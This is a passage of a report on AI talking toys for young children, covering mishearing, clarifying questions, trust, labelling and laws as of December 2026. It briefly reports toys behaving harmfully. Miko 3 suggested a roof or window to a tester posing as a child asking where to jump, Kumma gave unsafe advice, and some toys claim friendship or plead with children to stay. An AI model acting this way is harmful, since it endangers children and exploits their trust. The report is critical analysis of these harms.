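If the speaker hears a child's question correctly 60% of the time (*h*) and gives the right answer 95% of the time when it does (*c*), only 57% of its replies answer her question correctly. If she believes every reply, she will often be wrong. But if she stops using the speaker, she loses a source that is usually right when it hears her correctly. She would do better to keep asking and trust only the replies that clearly concern her question, or to have her father ask for her.

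This is a lot to expect of a four-year-old, who would have to understand that a machine can hear badly and still give good answers. The younger children in Li and Yow's study might be especially likely to give up, since they trusted an inaccurate robot less than an equally inaccurate person. But this is speculation, because the robot misnamed objects and didn't mishear anyone.

Whether it is worse for a child to give up on a speaker that mishears her or to believe its answer depends on the question. If she asks about seals and it keeps telling her about eels, she can still ask a parent, and little harm is done if she believes that seals eat worms. Believing the speaker would be much more serious if she asked whether she could eat some berries and it gave a confident answer about cherries.

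## Proposals for design, labelling and law

Several design proposals would make a machine's mistakes easier to notice without changing its speech recognition. For example, a speaker that mistakes "berries" for "cherries" would be less dangerous if its reply began, "You asked about cherries," because the child or an adult within earshot could then catch the mistake. Proposed laws mostly address other problems, such as unsuitable content, privacy or children's attachment to toys. Researchers have tested few of these ideas with three- to five-year-olds.

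### "Play what?"

If a machine recognises "play" but not the words after it, it can ask, "Play what?" The child then learns that the machine heard her, which word it recognised and which part to repeat. The silent duck gave children none of this information, and a vague "I'm not sure" gives them very little.

The evidence that clarifying questions would help is indirect. In the storytelling study, children aged four to eight repaired a larger share of breakdowns with an adult, who could look puzzled and ask "A bus?", than with GPT-4, which often continued the story from its own mistake. The adult and GPT-4 also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much a good question would help.

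When the machine doesn't hear what a child says, it can at least make that clear. This would help prevent what happened with the duck, when parents corrected children's pronunciation although nothing was wrong with it. "I didn't hear you" is better wording than "Please speak clearly", which blames the child. A spoken signal is probably better than a coloured light, which a three-year-old would have to learn to interpret.

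The harder problem is deciding when to ask. Speech recognisers can estimate the probability *p* that a transcript is right. Let *a* be the cost of asking, mostly annoyance, and *m* the cost of acting on a mistake. The machine should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *m* > *a*

If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the machine should ask whenever *p*, the probability that it has understood the child correctly, is below 75%. If the child is talking about berries or a sore tummy, a mistake might be 20 times as bad as a question, which would raise the threshold to 95%.

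Many sentences spoken by preschoolers would fall below either threshold. The best open model gets about 31% of words wrong at ages three to four. At that rate, a three-word sentence would come out entirely right only about a third of the time, if errors are independent. A toy that queried every doubtful sentence would be unbearable, so toys would have to let small errors pass in a made-up story and save their questions for requests, feelings and anything to do with safety.

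### One exchange with two endings

Suppose a four-year-old girl tells a toy, "Teddy's lost and I'm sad," while the tap is running, and the software transcribes "I'm sad" as "I'm Sam". An ordinary toy might reply, "Hi, Sam! Do you want to hear a story?" The girl gets no hint that it misheard her, so she may decide that it doesn't care about Teddy.

In a redesigned toy, the software would flag "Sam" as a doubtful word and "lost" as a possible sign of trouble. The toy could reply, "I heard that Teddy's lost. I didn't hear the last bit." If the child repeats that she is sad, and the software gets it right this time, the toy could say, "You're sad that Teddy's lost. I'm a toy, so I can't look for him. Let's tell your grown-up." The toy admits what it missed, says it is a toy when this matters to her, and sends her to someone who can look for Teddy, without claiming to be sad itself.

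This could still fail if she walks off instead of repeating herself, or if the software mishears her again because the tap is still running. After a second failure, the toy should probably stop asking and suggest finding an adult.

### Elinor answers back

The best evidence for responsive replies comes from television. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) worked with the broadcaster PBS KIDS on three versions of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*. In one, Elinor asked the viewer questions, and AI enabled her to respond to the answers. In another, she asked the same questions but, after a fixed wait, gave generic feedback whatever the child said. The third was the ordinary broadcast, with no interaction.

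Children who watched the responsive Elinor did better on a science test than either of the other groups. They also talked more and gave better answers than children who watched the generic version.

Good timing alone can make a character seem worth talking to, even when it understands nothing the child says. Carter and colleagues (2017) showed one group of children the original *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, in which Mickey asks a question, waits ten seconds and praises the viewer. For another group, a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as the child finished answering. Children answered 35% of Mickey's questions in the original and 73% when the praise followed their answers immediately.

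Commercial products have often fallen short of this. Xu, Branham and colleagues (2021), in *Are Current Voice Interfaces Designed to Support Children’s Language Development?*, tested 143 voice apps suitable for preschoolers. Adult testers gave each app a relevant answer, an off-topic answer and silence. They noted whether its feedback fitted the answer, would help a child who had gone off topic, and would encourage a silent child to try. Most of the apps could not hold an open-ended or extended conversation. The apps date from around the start of 2020, but the same method would work on a new toy, with a fourth test using partly inaudible speech.

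### Less frustration, more belief

Better replies should make children less frustrated, but they may also strengthen the belief that the machine understands. Even a reply like "I heard that Teddy's lost" carries this risk, since one child in Xu's interviews thought a speaker had a good memory because it repeated what she had told it.

It helps to separate how much of a child's speech a toy understands from how much she thinks it understands. Here is how two improvements might change the gap:

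| | Toy understands | Child expects | Overestimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original toy | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Better speech recognition | 75% | 85% | 10 points |
| Same recognition, smoother replies | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the dilemma arises mostly when a toy's replies hide its failures. A toy that hears better can reduce both frustration and overattribution, and one that says what it missed gives the child a reason to expect less of it.

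Better hearing doesn't make a toy care about a child, so anything that makes it seem more caring makes the child more mistaken. Designers could still allow warm, responsive replies about subjects such as snails and seashells while avoiding claims of feeling such as "I missed you."

The conference paper *AI and the Developing Child* addresses part of this question. The study assigned 240 children aged three to six to a conversational Elinor, one that gave generic feedback or one that did not interact, and measured learning, trust, enjoyment and closeness. But a child can feel close to a cartoon rabbit without thinking it understood her, so researchers would also need to ask what she thinks Elinor heard.

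### "I'm a toy" and "I'm your friend"

Few preschoolers seem to mistake a talking toy for a person. In Xu's interviews, far more children said that the speaker felt emotion than called it human. A toy that says "I don't have feelings" would therefore address a more common mistaken belief than one that says "I'm a computer", although nobody knows whether a four-year-old would accept that statement from a toy that laughs.

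Honesty can also spoil a game, as when Gabbo said that it couldn't open an imaginary present. A toy could instead reply, "Let's pretend I'm opening it. What's inside?" This would continue the game, and the word "pretend" would avoid suggesting that the toy can really open things.

A little more evidence supports removing claims of friendship. Grigoreva, Crean and Tasimi found that six- to nine-year-olds' desire to befriend a robot depended on what kind of mind the researchers said it had, and that children saw a robot described as having feelings as benevolent. A toy that talks about its own feelings might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test toys that describe themselves, or preschoolers.

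### When a child is sad

When a child is distressed, the toy can suggest finding a grown-up, or the maker's app can alert a parent. This addresses the worry that a child will confide in a toy and get no comfort from anyone.

The two methods differ in how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose one in 200 of the sentences a child says to a toy expresses real distress, and the software detects 80% of these but also flags 1% of the others. In 1,000 sentences, it would flag four real cases and about ten false ones, so only about 29% of its alerts would be real. A parent who gets these alerts at work may soon ignore them. If the toy instead just says, "Shall we tell your grown-up?", a false alarm does very little harm.

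Makers already offer some monitoring. Curio told Global News that it encourages parents to monitor conversations in its app. A psychologist interviewed for the same article doubted that this was realistic and suggested that parents sit with the child during play. Parents who read a log in the evening are also too late to comfort a child when she is upset.

### Playing together, in the living room

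An adult who joins in can explain a strange reply or say the toy is broken, as some parents did with the duck. Having a parent there need not spoil the fun. In Kim and colleagues' study of the animated red panda Fluffo, seven of 19 five- and six-year-olds liked the session with both Fluffo and a parent best, and eight preferred Fluffo alone. But the study did not measure whether parents corrected misunderstandings, and its brain results are weak evidence that they did.

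Keeping the toy in a shared room makes an adult more likely to overhear a child telling it "I'm sad", but televisions, siblings and other voices make its speech recognition less accurate. Noise is a bigger problem in nurseries, where practitioners also can't sit with one child and one toy for long. Short, planned sessions in a quiet corner therefore seem more sensible there than leaving the toy on a shelf. No trial appears to have compared these arrangements.

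#### Explaining the machine

The early-childhood organisation Zero to Three suggests things to say to a four-year-old, such as "It uses words, but it does not have feelings." Its *What Preschoolers Understand About AI* also warns that children this age may not understand that an AI toy can't keep a secret as a trusted adult can. The advice is clear and free to follow, but Zero to Three reports no trial of the sentences.

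There seems to be no published test of whether such an explanation changes how three- to five-year-olds trust a talking machine or react when it fails. The nearest evidence is the experiment with Sila, in which five- and six-year-olds who heard that their partner was a voice assistant put less effort into the conversation after an error. This suggests that what adults say about a machine can matter, but the researchers only called Sila a voice assistant and did not explain how it worked.

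Explanations can also have unexpected effects. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) reports that education about agents increased participants' feelings of friendship towards them. Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Affects Trust*, therefore recommend teaching an appropriate level of trust along with the technology. Their lessons covered how people program and train agents, which is much more than a one-sentence explanation could teach a four-year-old.

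Showing children a machine's mistakes might work better. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged seven to nine designed AI versions of their own toys. Teachers could insert factual errors so that the children would meet some wrong answers. When a toy did not behave as they expected, the children usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. A parent of a preschooler could mumble a request on purpose and let the child watch the toy get it wrong.

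### What "3+" on the box leaves out

Goodacre and Gibson's Cambridge report calls for clearer labels and for makers to test toys with children before selling them. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* summarises the report's other advice. Families should look closely at a toy's features, and early years practitioners should draw attention to the issue. Toy developers should consider psychological as well as physical safety. Language model companies should give access to their models only to developers with ethical design principles, and regulators should limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children.

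The limit on friendship claims targets emotional reliance directly. Labels and tests could address misunderstanding, but only if they measure how well a toy recognises young children's speech. American safety standards for toys deal with hazards such as choking, lead and fire, so "3+" on a box doesn't mean that the toy can understand a three-year-old. A useful label would give the toy's word error rate for children of that age in a room with other people talking.

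Tests with children need fairly large groups. If a problem affects 5% of children, a test with *n* children has a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing it, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. Even with that many children, a ten-minute session would not detect attachment, which takes weeks to develop.

### What recent toy tests found

In November 2026, a BBC investigation tested an AI teddy marketed as "perfect" for children as young as three. When asked how babies were made, it replied, "I can't help with killing you." According to TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* (2026), it had apparently misheard the question.

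A parent would reasonably call this unsuitable content, but a stricter filter might not have prevented it. The reply looks like a refusal, so a filter may have worked as intended on words the machine misheard. "I didn't hear you" would have been a better answer.

Most tests of AI toys focus on content. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. In one test, described in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), someone posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, and it suggested "Your roof or a window". Testers deliberately try to prompt unsuitable replies, so families shouldn't expect the 27% rate in ordinary play. Common Sense Media also found that replies were often too complex for young children and that the toys were "glitchy and unreliable". These findings bear more directly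 on misunderstanding, but lawmakers have given them less attention.

#### Should parents buy one?

In November 2026, Brookings advised against buying AI toys. Its article, *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season*, argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and that AI toys often break this rule. The child advocacy group Fairplay has also urged families not to buy AI toys, partly because the toys communicate like a trusted friend.

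Makers point to their safeguards. One company told Global News that its product's conversation is "structured rather than open-ended". Structure protects fairly well against unsuitable content, and the evidence for learning is also strongest for structured dialogue. It does less to limit attachment, since a scripted toy can still tell a child that it loves her. OpenAI suspended at least one customer, the maker of the teddy bear Kumma, after the consumer group PIRG reported the toy's unsafe advice, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

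Supporters include some experts in the field. Ying Xu writes in an essay for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center that she hopes children can benefit from AI's "new learning possibilities" without losing human connection. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) found that nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying an AI toy or similar device.

The two sides are partly discussing different products. Xu's results concern characters that ask planned questions about a story or a science programme, while Brookings and Fairplay are mostly worried about toys that chat about anything. Evidence that Elinor teaches science is therefore weak support for buying an open-ended talking toy. But the evidence against these toys also comes mainly from short observations and adult testers. It seems reasonable for parents not to buy one now, because the benefits for preschoolers are unproven and an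 ordinary stuffed toy is cheaper.

### The law in December 2026

California has gone furthest, with a ban on making or selling toys that contain a "companion chatbot", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) shows that it covers toys for children under 16. The four-year ban expires on 1 January 2031, so shops could still sell the toys for Christmas 2026. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), despite opposition from retailers.

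Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the ban, justified it by citing sexual content, advice on finding knives and matches, addictive features and privacy, but did not mention misunderstanding. The legal definition, however, is based on emotional reliance. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's "social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

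Other measures vary in how much they would do about either problem:

| Measure | Status | Misunderstanding | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California toy ban (SB 867) | Signed September 2026 | Only by removing toys | Yes, through its definition |
| California disclosure law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | No | Slightly, by requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| California chatbot law for minors | Signed September 2026 | No | Partly, through time limits and self-harm alerts |
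| US Senate toy bill (S. 5171) | Passed committee in August 2026 | Not named | Orders a study of emotional and social injury |
| US House toy ban (H.R. 8382) | Sent to committee in April 2026 | Only by removing toys | Only by removing toys |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | In force, but mostly applies from August 2030 | Not directly | Partly, through mental health risks |

The alerts in California's law for minors are narrower than the handover a preschooler needs. Companies must tell parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), so a three-year-old who says "I'm sad" would not trigger an alert.

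No federal law specifically covers AI in toys. The Consumer Product Safety Commission told Congress that it lacks explicit authority to evaluate mental or emotional harm, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026). Her bill would not change that directly. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* orders a study of children "in different stages of development" and gives two agencies two years to write an action plan. It puts no duties on toymakers, but it could produce the evidence about preschoolers that is now missing. The full Senate does not seem to have voted on it.

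Congressman Blake Moore (2026) has proposed banning chatbots in children's toys, mainly because of concerns about privacy, addictive use and explicit content. A broader Senate bill on chatbots, described in Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026), would require parental consent for children under 13, ban targeted advertising to minors and limit manipulative features. Of these provisions, only the limit on manipulative features might stop a toy from pleading with a child to stay.

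A Maryland bill would set up a panel to audit AI toys independently, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026). The panel could choose to test for mishearing. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* describes a New York bill to ban chatbot toys, as well as state measures that restrict chatbots from fostering emotional attachment.

The EU regulation will require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health, which could include attachment. However, most of today's three-year-olds will be at school before it applies. The United Kingdom is still consulting, TechRadar reports. Officials from its product safety regulator discussed the Cambridge findings with researchers and LEGO at a meeting in Parliament, according to The Childhood Trust's *House of Commons Roundtable Discussion on AI Research*.

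California's definition leaves two gaps for preschoolers. It exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, although much of the evidence that young children overestimate machines comes from such speakers. A toymaker might also argue that a bear that forgets every conversation can't sustain a relationship. If a court agreed, the bear could stay on sale, though it would mishear children as often as a bear with a memory and be worse at following what they meant.
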